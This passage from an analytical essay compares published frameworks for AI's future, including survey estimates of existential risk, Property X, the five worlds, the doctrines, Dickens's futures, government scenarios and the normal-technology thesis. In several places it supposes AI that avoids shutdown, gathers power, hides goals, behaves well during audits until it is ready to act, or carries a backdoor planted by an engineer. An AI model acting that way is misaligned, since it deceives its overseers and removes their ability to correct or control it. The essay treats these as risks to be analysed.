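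Smaller changes of wording also affect the answers. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents different versions of their extinction question. In the main version, respondents estimated how likely it is that progress in AI will wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. In another, they estimated how likely it is that people's inability to control advanced AI will cause the same result. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause that result. Yet the median was 10% for loss of control and 5% for the main version. The two groups differed less than these medians suggest, since 51% of respondents gave at least 10% for loss of control and 47% did for AI in general. Many people answer in round numbers, so a few extra answers of 10% can double the median.

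The format of the answer had a larger effect. The survey also asked everyone to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity. "Extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction, got 9% on average. The direct question about extinction or disempowerment got an average of 16.2%, even though it didn't assume that such machines would ever exist. One likely explanation is that the list reminds people of the other four outcomes. The median was 5% both times, so the format mostly affected people with high estimates.

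The same people explain why the mean, 16.2%, is so far above the median, 5%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. With answers this spread out, no single number represents the group. Kauk also asked 241 language models the question in November 2026, and their answers were much closer together, with a median of 10%. This adds little, because the models were probably trained on what people have written about the subject, including the surveys.

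Estimates also depend on who answers. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was around 50% before the discussion began, on a slightly altered version of the researchers' question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference from the researchers' estimate partly to the kind of person who attends such an event. People who decline to answer can also skew the results. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers whom Grace's team invited. He declined because he thought many of the questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. About one in seven of those invited took part. Grace and colleagues checked for bias and found that most groups of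 researchers responded at similar rates, but this check could miss people who declined because of their opinions.

Nobody can yet check the accuracy of forecasts for 2100, so these figures are better evidence of how much experts disagree than of how large the risk is. But they do suggest that experts as a group don't dismiss the danger. Even among the researchers who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

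### Why the axes are not independent

Most of the dangers above grow with the power of the AI, so the probability of catastrophe depends on whether AI becomes transformative. Suppose transformative AI has a 40% chance of arriving, and the chance of a catastrophe is 25% if it arrives and 5% if it doesn't. Here, a future counts as dangerous if the catastrophe happens. The worst quadrant, transformative and dangerous, then has a probability of 40% × 25% = 10%, and the limited and dangerous quadrant has a probability of 60% × 5% = 3%. The total probability of catastrophe is 13%.

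Now suppose that someone knows only the two totals, 40% for transformation and 13% for catastrophe, and multiplies them as if they were independent.

| Quadrant | Correct | If the axes were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative and dangerous | 10% | 5.2% |
| Transformative and safe | 30% | 34.8% |
| Limited and dangerous | 3% | 7.8% |
| Limited and safe | 57% | 52.2% |

The shortcut cuts the worst quadrant almost in half and makes limited AI look more than twice as dangerous as it is. With T for transformative AI, L for limited AI and C for catastrophe, as before, the error is

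P(T and C) − P(T) × P(C) = P(T) × P(L) × [P(C given T) − P(C given L)].

The error here is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 4.8 percentage points. It disappears only if one of the two kinds of AI is certain, or if catastrophe is equally likely with both. It is largest when transformation is about as likely as not, which is roughly the probability many forecasters give.

If a catastrophe happens in this example, there is a 77% chance (10 ÷ 13) that AI was transformative. Because danger depends on transformation, news about capability also changes the estimated danger, even if nobody has learned anything about safety. If the chance of transformative AI rises from 40% to 60%, the total danger rises from 13% to 17%.

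There is some evidence that experts think more transformative AI would be more dangerous. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median estimate of the risk that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. The forecasters' main reason was that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some of them expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt protective laws. The experts attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk to AI in the rapid case, and about 30% in the slow one.

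But these figures can't fill in the grid, because the panel never gave a probability for each scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel's first results, reported a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) quotes the question panelists actually answered, which was what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for events. Someone who thought rapid progress had a 23% chance might expect almost nobody to choose it. The same critique argues that even the "slow" scenario describes something close to AGI. If so, the 2% is not a figure for limited AI, and the true gap between the rows may be wider.

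How much danger depends on transformation also varies with the catastrophe. With limited AI, the risk that humans permanently lose influence is close to zero, but the risk of a cyberattack that costs $100 billion may be nearly as high as with transformative AI.

### Limiting capability or limiting autonomy

The total danger in the example can fall from 13% to 9% in two ways. The chance of transformative AI could drop from 40% to 20%, or transformative AI could stay just as likely but become safer, with its chance of causing a catastrophe dropping from 25% to 15%. The transformative and safe quadrant shrinks from 30% to 15% in the first case but grows to 34% in the second.

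In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) use a similar grid to sort AI systems, whereas the four quadrants sort futures. One axis is how capable a system is. The other is how much it has of "Property X", their name for a cluster of traits that includes acting like an agent, planning far ahead, and understanding who has power and how to influence events. They argue that a system with a lot of both is dangerous unless someone has solved alignment first. Such a system would tend to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal.

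A system's capability and its level of Property X can differ widely. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well, but it has no plans, and Matteucci and colleagues rate its Property X as low or absent. They give a high rating to Gato, a DeepMind system that could play games and control a robot arm, although it was not especially good at most of its tasks. They rate the 2023 version of ChatGPT as low to medium. Matteucci and colleagues relied on their own judgement for these ratings, since nobody had a reliable way to measure the property.

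The paper compares the problem to cutting carbon emissions from power stations. A country can generate less electricity, which corresponds to capping AI capability; use cleaner sources, which corresponds to capping Property X; or capture the carbon, which corresponds to solving alignment. The paper treats pursuing all three as ideal, but concentrates on steering developers towards systems with little of Property X.

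A cap on capability is easier to enforce than a cap on Property X, because regulators can use rough signs such as the computing power used in training, but it also gives up useful tools. A cap on Property X would allow very capable tools, but regulators would need tests that can detect planning and deception. Matteucci and colleagues suggest using the rough signs to decide which systems need the more expensive tests. Their cap on Property X would do little about misuse, though. An AlphaFold-like tool that designed toxins for anyone who asked would have almost none of the property, and Matteucci and colleagues deliberately leave such hazards out of their analysis.

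A serious objection to capping Property X is that useful autonomy and dangerous autonomy may be the same thing. A company pays for an agent that can take a vague goal, make a plan, work around obstacles and carry on for days without help. An agent with the wrong goal would need exactly these abilities to do great harm. Competition makes the cap even harder to adopt, since a company or an army that accepted it could lose to one that didn't. Matteucci and colleagues acknowledge these incentives. They also suspect that the two axes reinforce each other, because seeking power makes a system more capable, and a more capable system better understands how to get power.

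They reply that most of the benefits don't require the property. They expect that tools under close human control could speed up work on new drugs, materials, fusion power and medical diagnosis, because people already make progress on these problems and would only need help to go faster. One design they cite is Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, in which a highly automated research process produces many narrow tools, each for one kind of job. The process itself would have more of the property, but it would not act directly on the world.

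The reply is convincing for a tool like AlphaFold, but weaker for the economy as a whole. Since 2023 the leading companies have moved towards agents that work alone for hours, so the market has so far moved as the objection predicts. Matteucci and colleagues also concede that their restrictions would hold back long-term strategic planning, some military operations and autonomous scientific discovery, which is one of Karnofsky's three routes to transformative AI. A strict cap on Property X could therefore make transformation slower or less likely, and lose some of the benefits it was meant to preserve.

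## The published frameworks compared

Several published frameworks divide up the future of AI, but few use exactly the two questions behind the four quadrants. Some sort futures, some sort people's beliefs about the future, and Matteucci and colleagues' grid sorts AI systems. Only some include recommendations for what to work on in each case.

### Five Worlds of AI

*Five Worlds of AI*, an April 2023 blog post by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, imitates a well-known 1995 paper in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. In that paper, Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that differ in how hard it is to solve problems whose answers are easy to check. (A finished sudoku is easy to check, but filling one in can take a long time.) In Algorithmica, computers can solve all such problems quickly, so they can break almost any code. In Heuristica, hard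 cases exist, but people hardly ever come across one. In Pessiland, hard cases are common, but nobody can use them to make a secure code. Minicrypt allows secure codes between people who already share a secret key, and Cryptomania also allows them between strangers. Nobody has yet proved which of these worlds we live in.

Mathematical facts determine which of Impagliazzo's worlds is real, so only one can be, and the answer never changes. Aaronson and Barak acknowledge that their own worlds are looser. AI's effect depends on laws and human choices as well as mathematics, so the future could mix several of their worlds, move from one to another, or match none. Aaronson and Barak describe extreme cases and give no probabilities.

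They first ask whether AI fizzles. If it doesn't, they ask whether civilisation recognisably continues, and then whether the result is good or bad.

- *AI-Fizzle*: AI soon runs out of steam, perhaps because the cost of making it more reliable rises too fast. It takes over some jobs and raises productivity, but it disappoints people, as nuclear power did.
- *Futurama*: AI causes a revolution as large as the scientific, industrial or information revolution. It does many of the tasks of human experts at a small fraction of the cost, people still treat it as a tool, and on the whole it does a lot of good.
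- *AI-Dystopia*: The technology is much the same as in Futurama, but governments and companies use it for surveillance, and a tiny elite grows rich while many people lose their jobs. Rulers no longer depend on people who might refuse an order.
- *Singularia*: AI improves itself without human data or hardware and becomes something like an alien civilisation. It treats people kindly and gives them unlimited abundance.
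- *Paperclipalypse*: AI becomes just as powerful, but it is hostile or indifferent to people, and humanity dies out. The name refers to an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the last world doesn't require a single strange goal. An AI could have thousands of desires, most easy to satisfy, and still use up everything within reach to satisfy the rest. Barak replied that a thousand goals of that strength are basically the same as one. He also expects advanced AI to preserve humanity, because it could never predict the future well enough to be sure that people would be useless to it. That uncertainty gives an AI a reason to keep some people alive, but not to leave them in charge.

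None of the five worlds covers AI that is both limited and dangerous. Aaronson and Barak assume that if AI fizzles, its effects will be limited "for both good and bad", which leaves out a disappointing AI that still helps someone design a pathogen. Futurama and AI-Dystopia could each fall on either side of the line between limited and transformative AI, because a change as large as the computer revolution would fall short of Karnofsky's threshold. AI-Dystopia is an existential catastrophe only if people can never escape it, and Aaronson and Barak don't say whether they can.

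### Forecasts on the five worlds

Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) asks forecasters to divide 100% among the worlds. The question opened in January 2024, and with 245 participants the forecast was 29.9% for Futurama, 26.3% for AI-Dystopia and 18.3% for Singularia. That leaves 25.5% for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse together. If the site lists the most likely answers first, neither can be above 18.3%, so each has at least 7.2%.

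These forecasters were fairly sure that AI won't fizzle, but much less sure that it will turn out well. Assuming AI doesn't fizzle and civilisation recognisably continues, they gave AI-Dystopia a 47% chance (26.3 ÷ 56.2). Their forecast isn't directly comparable with that of the expert panel, which looks much less confident about AI's impact and put transformative AI at about 35% by 2040. The Metaculus question runs for ten more years, and Futurama and AI-Dystopia both include revolutions too small to count as transformative.

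The question resolves on 1 January 2050, so forecasters will get no feedback for decades and lose little in the meantime by being careless. Forecasters who care only about their score also have no reason to put any probability on Paperclipalypse, because nobody would be left to score a correct forecast. If civilisation continues, someone will have to decide which world 2050 looks like. Aaronson and Barak admit that the same future could be Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others, so the near tie between these two may partly reflect doubts about how the question will resolve.

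### Silver's chart of good and bad effects

Silver's chart of good and bad outcomes at each level of his Technological Richter Scale is the published framework closest to the four quadrants, because it amounts to a set of conditional probabilities. At level 10, where AI starts a new epoch for the planet, the chart has only very good and very bad outcomes, and Silver gives each a 50% chance.

Multiplying this by the expert panel's 11% chance of level 10 by 2040 gives a 5.5% chance that AI reaches that level by then and turns out very badly. The calculation combines two sources that might be inconsistent, but it shows how the chart could be used with a forecast of AI's impact.

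Mowshowitz finds the chart too pessimistic about level 8 and too optimistic about level 10. If AI stops at level 8, about as important as the internet, he thinks there is at least a 70% chance that its effects will be extraordinarily good. At that level, he worries only that AI could enable some highly disruptive technology before anyone has a defence against it, a case that belongs in the limited and dangerous quadrant.

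At level 10, Mowshowitz thinks the odds are against humanity even if developers solve alignment. He argues that if everyone has a capable AI that does what its owner wants, companies and countries that let their AIs make the decisions will beat those that don't. People will therefore hand over more and more control to increasingly ruthless systems. To prevent this, they would have to agree on a way to limit the competition and then enforce it. He doesn't derive a probability from this argument, and he says much of his remaining hope comes from the chance that he is thinking about the problem the wrong way.

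He also complains that most people who argue AI will be fine are really arguing that it won't reach level 10. He would prefer them to say they expect about level 8 but would be very worried about level 9 or above. Readers could then tell a low P(T), like Burry's, from a low P(C given T), like Huang's.

### Three camps and a nearly empty corner

Adam David Long's 2023 framework sorts positions in the public debate into three groups. *Boosters* expect AI to bring great benefits and dismiss the existential danger. *Doomers* believe AI could wipe out humanity and that other problems hardly matter by comparison. *Realists* think extinction is a remote possibility that distracts from present harms, such as propaganda and software that unfairly denies people loans or jobs.

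Long argues that on almost every important issue, two of these camps oppose the third, which confuses a public that expects two sides. His example is the Munk Debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Long counts LeCun as a booster and Mitchell as a realist, so although they were allies on this question, they might well disagree about regulating the AI that companies already sell.

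Readers pointed out people who don't fit the camps. Bengio shares concerns with two of them, because he worries about both extinction and AI concentrating power. The heads of the leading AI companies say AI could be catastrophic, yet they build it as fast as they can. One reader suggested that the missing axis is how hard the danger is to prevent. On this view, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, could agree with Yudkowsky about the size of the danger but support very different policies, because he is more confident that developers can deal with it.

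Another reader redrew the debate as a two-by-two grid, with the speed of progress towards AGI on one axis and risk on the other. Boosters belong in the fast and safe corner, doomers in the fast and dangerous one, and realists in the slow and dangerous one. Long could hardly think of anyone for the slow and safe corner, and the reader suggested only the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks AI will eventually be enormously important but expects smaller effects in the near term. The reader suggested that people who expect little from AI seldom join a debate about it because they see less to gain or fear and worry about other problems instead.

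But the corner is less empty than it looks. LeCun belongs there at least as much as among the boosters, because he expects human-level AI to take much longer than most boosters do and sees no existential danger in it. Burry belongs there too. The reader's explanation is still plausible, though, and it means that the number of people who argue for a view is a poor guide to how many hold it. The expert panel thought AI more likely than not to stay below the transformative threshold until 2040, even though most of the prominent arguments are about what happens if it doesn't.

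### The dominance, extinction and replacement doctrines

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a paper for a 2026 conference on AI safety and ethics, sorts experts largely by what they expect of *superintelligence*, which is AI that surpasses the best human minds in every field.

- The *dominance doctrine* holds that the first country or company to build superintelligence could dominate the rest of the world. Once AI can do AI research, even a small lead keeps growing. The leader can then use its AI to design weapons that disable its rivals' defences at little cost.
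- The *extinction doctrine* holds that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and then die out or permanently lose its power.
- The *replacement doctrine* holds that AI will take over some or most human tasks but leave states and markets recognisable. It won't cause extinction or let one country conquer the others.

Proponents of the extinction doctrine and the dominance doctrine largely agree about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become, but they disagree about whether anyone will solve alignment in time. Solving it would rule out the extinction doctrine's main scenario but make the dominance doctrine's main scenario more likely, since a country must be able to control a superintelligence to use it as a weapon.

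The dominance doctrine describes a dangerous future even though the AI obeys its owners. One power ruling everyone else forever could itself be an existential catastrophe. The paper also argues that a victorious democracy might not stay democratic, because whoever controlled the AI could overthrow the government. That person might be a single engineer who had hidden a backdoor in the system.

The replacement doctrine is much broader than the other two. Its followers include people who expect AI to automate only parts of jobs, but the paper also counts essays in which Altman and Amodei imagine AI doing most jobs and greatly speeding up science. Such AI would easily pass Karnofsky's test for transformative AI, so the doctrine covers both limited and transformative AI. Amodei has said things that fit all three doctrines, since he has also put the chance of catastrophe, including from misuse,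 at 10–25% and argued that democracies need to stay ahead in AI. The paper accepts that many experts hedge in this way.

The paper predicts that people who hold different doctrines will clash. A country that believed in dominance might take extreme measures to stop its rivals from building advanced AI, and a country that believed in replacement would see those measures as unprovoked aggression. The paper doesn't recommend a policy for each doctrine. Its four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and Conjecture, an AI company concerned with safety. Their sympathies may explain why they put everyone who expects neither conquest nor loss of control into one loose category.

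### Dickens's three futures

In *Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures*, Dickens (2026) asks what people who care about all sentient beings, including animals, should work on. He sorts futures by how soon superintelligence arrives and, if it arrives soon, by whether people are on track to solve alignment.

| Future | Work that Dickens assigns to it |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence is a long way off | Projects that take a long time, such as moral philosophy, decision theory, basic theories of alignment, and traditional animal advocacy |
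| It is close, and people are on track to solve alignment | Research on getting superintelligence to care about all sentient beings, making language models friendlier to animals, and animal advocacy aimed at AI developers |
| It is close, and people are not on track | Campaigning for a pause, regulations that enforce safety rules, and alignment research |

Dickens argues that in the third future, none of the work in the other two rows will do any good, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy everything of value. He thinks people who care about these problems should divide themselves among the three futures, though individuals usually do better to specialise. He says that in most fields, extra effort becomes less productive only after more than 80,000 hours, about a whole working life.

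James Faville objected to each row. Long projects may still be possible if superintelligence is close, because AIs doing research could do decades of thinking in a few months. Solving alignment doesn't guarantee that an AI with good values will shape the future, since someone could use an obedient AI to seize power. Decision theory might help even if alignment fails, because people could use it to make an unaligned superintelligence behave somewhat better.

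The objection about seizing power is the most serious, because it shows that the second future contains two very different cases, a safe one and the world of the dominance doctrine. Work on aligning AI with animal welfare would achieve little if a dictator chose the AI's goals. Another reader made the similar point that solving alignment makes the concentration of power a more important problem. The objection about long projects is weaker as a criticism of Dickens. He considers leaving foundational questions to superintelligent assistants, but replies that he can't see how the world could become stable enough for that without answering some of them first.

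Dickens's first future doesn't match the limited row exactly, because he sorts futures by when superintelligence will arrive rather than by how large AI's effect will be. An AI that transforms the world in 2090 is a long way off but still transformative. To someone deciding what to do this year, it may look much like limited AI, but it calls for different preparations.

### Government scenarios

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, is a tool for testing policies. It updates GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which the office prepared for an AI safety summit in November 2023. For the earlier set, the office chose five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, and experts voted for the five most useful of the remaining 13. The update keeps most of this structure but has six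 uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, the displacement of workers, and cooperation between countries.

The five new scenarios follow three paths for capability.

| Path to 2030 | Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | Slow Burn | AI adds little to growth, and defences mostly keep up with attacks |
| Progress slows | Open Frontier | Powerful models are freely available, and attackers outpace defenders |
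| Progress continues | Augmented Growth | The economy booms, people still oversee most tasks, and systems are mostly secure |
| Progress continues | Transformation Economy | Systems are mostly safe but displace many office workers, and most of the profits go overseas |
| Progress takes off | Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at almost everything and has hidden goals of its own |

The first two scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, both score 1 out of 5 for capability. Slow Burn scores 4 out of 5 for security, while Open Frontier scores 2 at most, largely because anyone can get models nearly as good as the best. Danger in these scenarios depends on who has the AI as well as what it can do. Open Frontier is therefore one of the few published scenarios in which AI is limited but dangerous, although its "widespread malicious use" might fall short of a catastrophe.

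At the top of the scale, danger does come with capability. Take-Off, the only scenario with very advanced AI, is dangerous, so officials who use the set will never test a policy against a safe superintelligence. In the earlier set, two scenarios shared the highest capability score, and they scored 1 and 4 for safety. But that set deliberately left out mostly good futures, and the office added Augmented Growth to make the new set more balanced.

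GO-Science leaves British government action out of its scenarios so that officials can add a policy and see what changes. This fits the rule that danger should be judged without the intervention under discussion. But the scenarios follow that rule only for British policy. The Augmented Growth scenario is secure partly because allied countries have agreed on safety standards, so officials can't use it to see what would happen without them.

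Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) vary only AI capability in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. In their four scenarios, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They score AI from 1 to 5 on nine kinds of ability, including language, creativity and handling objects, and add eight variants, such as a "Digital-Only AI" that is poor at physical work. They leave governments to work out what dangers follow. This keeps the scenarios neutral, but two futures with the same AI and very different levels of danger would look identical.

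Neither government set gives probabilities. After interviewing nine experts, Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence couldn't rule out any of their scenarios. They used evidence up to October 2025, and one scenario now looks out of date. AI in 2030 would handle tasks that take a person hours if progress stalled, and hours or days if it slowed. By late 2026 the best models could already finish week-long software tasks in tests, although they did much worse at real work.

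### Whether outcomes can guide action

The main criticism of the five worlds is that they classify outcomes, while people have to act on what is true now. Two worlds could be almost identical today and differ only in one person's decision, yet one could end as Singularia and the other as Paperclipalypse. Critics therefore thought the categories gave little help to anyone working on AI.

Aaronson and Barak give advice about regulation for each world. If AI fizzles, regulation isn't very important. In Futurama, regulation should keep the world from sliding into AI-Dystopia, mainly by keeping power out of the hands of a few companies or governments. They would test AI before its release, somewhat as regulators test drugs, but put more effort into defending against criminals than into keeping the technology from the public. In Singularia, regulation would be unnecessary. In Paperclipalypse, anything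 short of a worldwide shutdown enforced by armies might be futile, because almost anyone with a few billion dollars could build the fatal system. They suggest this is a reason to concentrate on the other worlds, however likely Paperclipalypse is.

The advice for the last two worlds shows that the critics have a point. Suppose Singularia and Paperclipalypse each have a 10% chance, and a safety law would change these to 12% and 8%. The law would be extremely valuable. But by Aaronson and Barak's reasoning it would be unnecessary in one world and futile in the other, so nobody would bother to pass it. The mistake is to assume the outcome first and then ask what a law could add. The value of an action *a* is

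V(*a*) = Σ P(*w* given *a*) × U(*w*),

where the sum runs over the possible worlds *w*, and U(*w*) is how good each world is. A list of outcomes helps with U, because it makes people think about what they want. An action matters because of how it changes the probabilities, and the list says nothing about those.

The criticism goes too far when applied to the other worlds. Futurama and AI-Dystopia share the same technology, and Aaronson and Barak recommend laws that would make Futurama more likely. They treat the technology as given and the outcome as something people can change, which is how such a framework should work. People can also partly observe whether AI is fizzling as it happens, by following its costs and abilities. Paperclipalypse is the difficult case, because AI might pretend to be a harmless tool until it was ready to act, and until then people could easily believe they were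 living in Futurama.

Dickens's categories do better because they describe conditions. Whether alignment is "on track" to be solved is a fact about the present that people can change. But nobody knows how to measure it, and the dominance and extinction doctrines disagree about it, so two people could accept all of Dickens's advice and still do opposite things.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, offers a more practical approach. He argues that AI resembles nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and earlier waves of computing all at once, and he assigns work to each comparison. The nuclear one calls for independent audits and export controls, the industrial one for retraining and competition policy, and the computing one for attention to privacy and open-source software. He also lists five tests of whether AI is still a normal technology:

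- Simple trends still predict how well AI performs.
- AI systems don't substantially improve themselves without human oversight.
- Audits and incident reports reduce harm.
- Computing power, energy and data still limit progress.
- Schools, courts and labour markets adapt within years and aren't overwhelmed within months.

People can check these conditions now and change their plans if one of them fails. METR's work inside Anthropic, for example, is relevant to the test of self-improvement. The tests are less useful against deception, because a deceptive AI that behaved well during audits would appear to pass the test about reducing harm. Some tests would also give little warning, because it could be too late to prepare once institutions were overwhelmed.

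The frameworks use different thresholds, so matching them to the quadrants takes some judgement. Only Silver's chart and Open Frontier clearly cover AI that is limited and dangerous. Most harms that Long's realists fear, such as biased software, are not catastrophic.

| Framework | Limited and safe | Limited and dangerous | Transformative and safe | Transformative and dangerous | Does it say what to do? |
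|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson and Barak | AI-Fizzle | None | Futurama, Singularia | Paperclipalypse, and AI-Dystopia if permanent | Yes, about regulation |
| Silver | Good outcomes up to level 8 | Very bad outcomes up to level 8 | Good outcomes at levels 9 and 10 | Very bad outcomes at levels 9 and 10 | No |
| Long, with the reader's grid | Sceptics | Realists, loosely | Boosters | Doomers | No |
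| *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* | Replacement, if AI does only some jobs | None | Replacement, if AI does most jobs | Dominance, extinction | No, but it predicts conflicting policies |
| Dickens | Superintelligence far off, roughly | None | Close and on track, if nobody seizes power | Close and not on track | Yes |
| GO-Science, 2026 | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, roughly | Take-Off | No, it is for testing policies |
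| Hobbs and colleagues | Progress stalls or slows | Same scenarios, since danger is not an axis | Progress accelerates, and perhaps continues | Same scenarios, since danger is not an axis | No |
| Makrehchi | Continuity with earlier computing | Risk, in part | Industrial transformation | Risk | Yes |

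## Priorities if AI stays limited

AI could stay limited because its abilities stop improving well before it can do most jobs, or because people adopt it too slowly for it to transform society even as its abilities improve. If abilities stall, rivals catch up with the leading companies and AI becomes a cheap commodity. If adoption is slow, the systems inside the laboratories keep getting stronger, and a government that judges AI only by its effect on the economy could underestimate what is coming.

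### If AI is limited and safe

AI still does plenty of harm in this quadrant, but it is the kind that faulty products and powerful companies have always done. Much of the thinking about how to deal with it comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

One of their examples shows why consumer protection matters. The medical software company Epic developed a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. If the law made sellers test such tools in ordinary hospital use, or pay for the harm when they failed, sellers would have a strong reason to find these errors before release.

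Companies sometimes already have a reason to be careful. Waymo developed self-driving cars carefully and did well, while its competitor Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. But people can usually tell when a car has caused a crash, and it is much harder to tell whether a social media feed has made someone ill or hiring software has rejected someone unfairly. Regulators can therefore do the most good where harm is hard to trace.

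Competition law matters most if AI's abilities stall. Rivals can then match the leading models, and the leaders may try to keep their customers by buying competitors or making it hard to switch. A market with only one or two models is also less secure. Computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. A flaw in a dominant AI model could similarly affect every product that relies on it.

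Retraining makes more sense if AI stays limited than in a transformative future, because a two-year course is worthwhile only if the job it leads to lasts. Some copywriters and translators have already lost their work to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many other jobs to change rather than disappear, as people spend more of their time telling AI what to do and checking the results. They cite Karen Levy's account of truck drivers, who besides driving also inspect their vehicles, secure loads, make repairs and deal with paperwork. Software that drove on the motorway would leave most of this other work to people.

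Governments also need to know who would lose money if investors have expected too much of AI. Suppose a company borrows $8 billion of the $10 billion it spends on a data centre. If the data centre turns out to be worth only $5 billion, the owners lose their whole $2 billion and the lenders lose $3 billion. If the owners had borrowed nothing, they would bear the full $5 billion loss. The danger to the wider economy therefore depends on how much AI spending is funded by debt and whether banks and pension funds hold that debt. Financial regulators can find this out without predicting when prices will fall. The same losses could occur even if AI eventually proves transformative, because the loans may fall due before the revenue arrives.

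Slow AI progress also leaves time for research that takes decades. Dickens assigns moral philosophy and basic theories of alignment to a future where superintelligence is far off. If AI stays limited forever, nobody will need a theory of how to align superintelligence, so the case for this research depends on the chance that AI will eventually become much more capable. Research into why present systems fail is useful whether or not that happens.

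Treating AI as dangerous when it is safe does harm. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) gives the example of encryption software in the 1990s. American officials feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages, so they restricted exports, proposed guaranteed government access to private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his software. Courts and later officials undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

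Licences for advanced AI models could do similar damage. A large company can pay for lawyers and wait for approval, but a small one often can't, so licences would protect the leading companies from competition. Hospitals and schools would get useful tools later, and independent researchers would find it harder to study the models. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients a delayed product would have helped.

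### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, as they have with electricity and the internet, even if its effects are large. They argue that AI will spread slowly, that ordinary methods can control it, and that societies should get better at coping with harm instead of restricting who may have the technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly because organizations take time to put new capabilities to use. A company can release a model to everyone overnight, but a hospital still has to learn when the model is wrong and rearrange its work around that. This takes longest where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 kinds of software that make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether they will commit another crime. Most used statistical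 techniques that are decades old. Even when many people use AI, they may not use it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

Learning from experience is slow for the same reason. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after only hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their developers couldn't let them learn by crashing.

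Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people should worry about how much power an AI has, which depends on both its capability and what people let it do. An organisation can limit a system to the files it needs, install a circuit breaker that stops it when something looks wrong, make its actions reversible, and audit it regularly. Nobody would give important work to a system that had behaved badly in minor jobs. An AI could behave well until it had enough power to act without restraint, and leading models have already shown some deception, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this an engineering problem that AI can help to solve. They also doubt that AI will far surpass people who use AI themselves. For example, they predict that it won't do much better than trained teams at forecasting elections.

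"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show whether it is. The paper compares it to an asteroid that seemed in early 2025 to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements all but ruled out an impact.

They therefore prefer *resilience*, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, over *nonproliferation*, limiting who can get powerful AI. A model often lacks the information to distinguish harmful uses from harmless ones. A persuasive email could belong to an advertising campaign or a fraud, and only the sender knows which. Email filters and secure browsers work against the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Restrictions also get harder to enforce over time, because knowledge of how to build models is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper.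 This isn't an argument against regulating AI's present harms, and a review on the legal site Jotwell points out that the thesis doesn't extend to laws on deepfakes or lost jobs.

The thesis doesn't fit neatly into any quadrant. It describes limited AI for the next decade or two, but in the long run Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI could automate most mental work, much as the Industrial Revolution led to machines doing most physical work. That would meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, even if it took decades. Their view of danger is also mixed, since they call the risk of bioweapons real and leave military AI out of their analysis.

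A person can therefore accept half of the thesis. Because growth looks average and unemployment is low, the journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI is affecting jobs slowly. But he expects AI to become dangerous quickly in many areas and thinks this justifies government limits on what companies may release. His position belongs in the limited and dangerous quadrant, at least for now.

### The reply from the authors of *AI 2027*

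*AI 2027*, also published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. It concedes that there were still no good AI tools for predicting sepsis, but cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and suggests that this mostly happened without their institutions' involvement. The scenario also requires only AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly.

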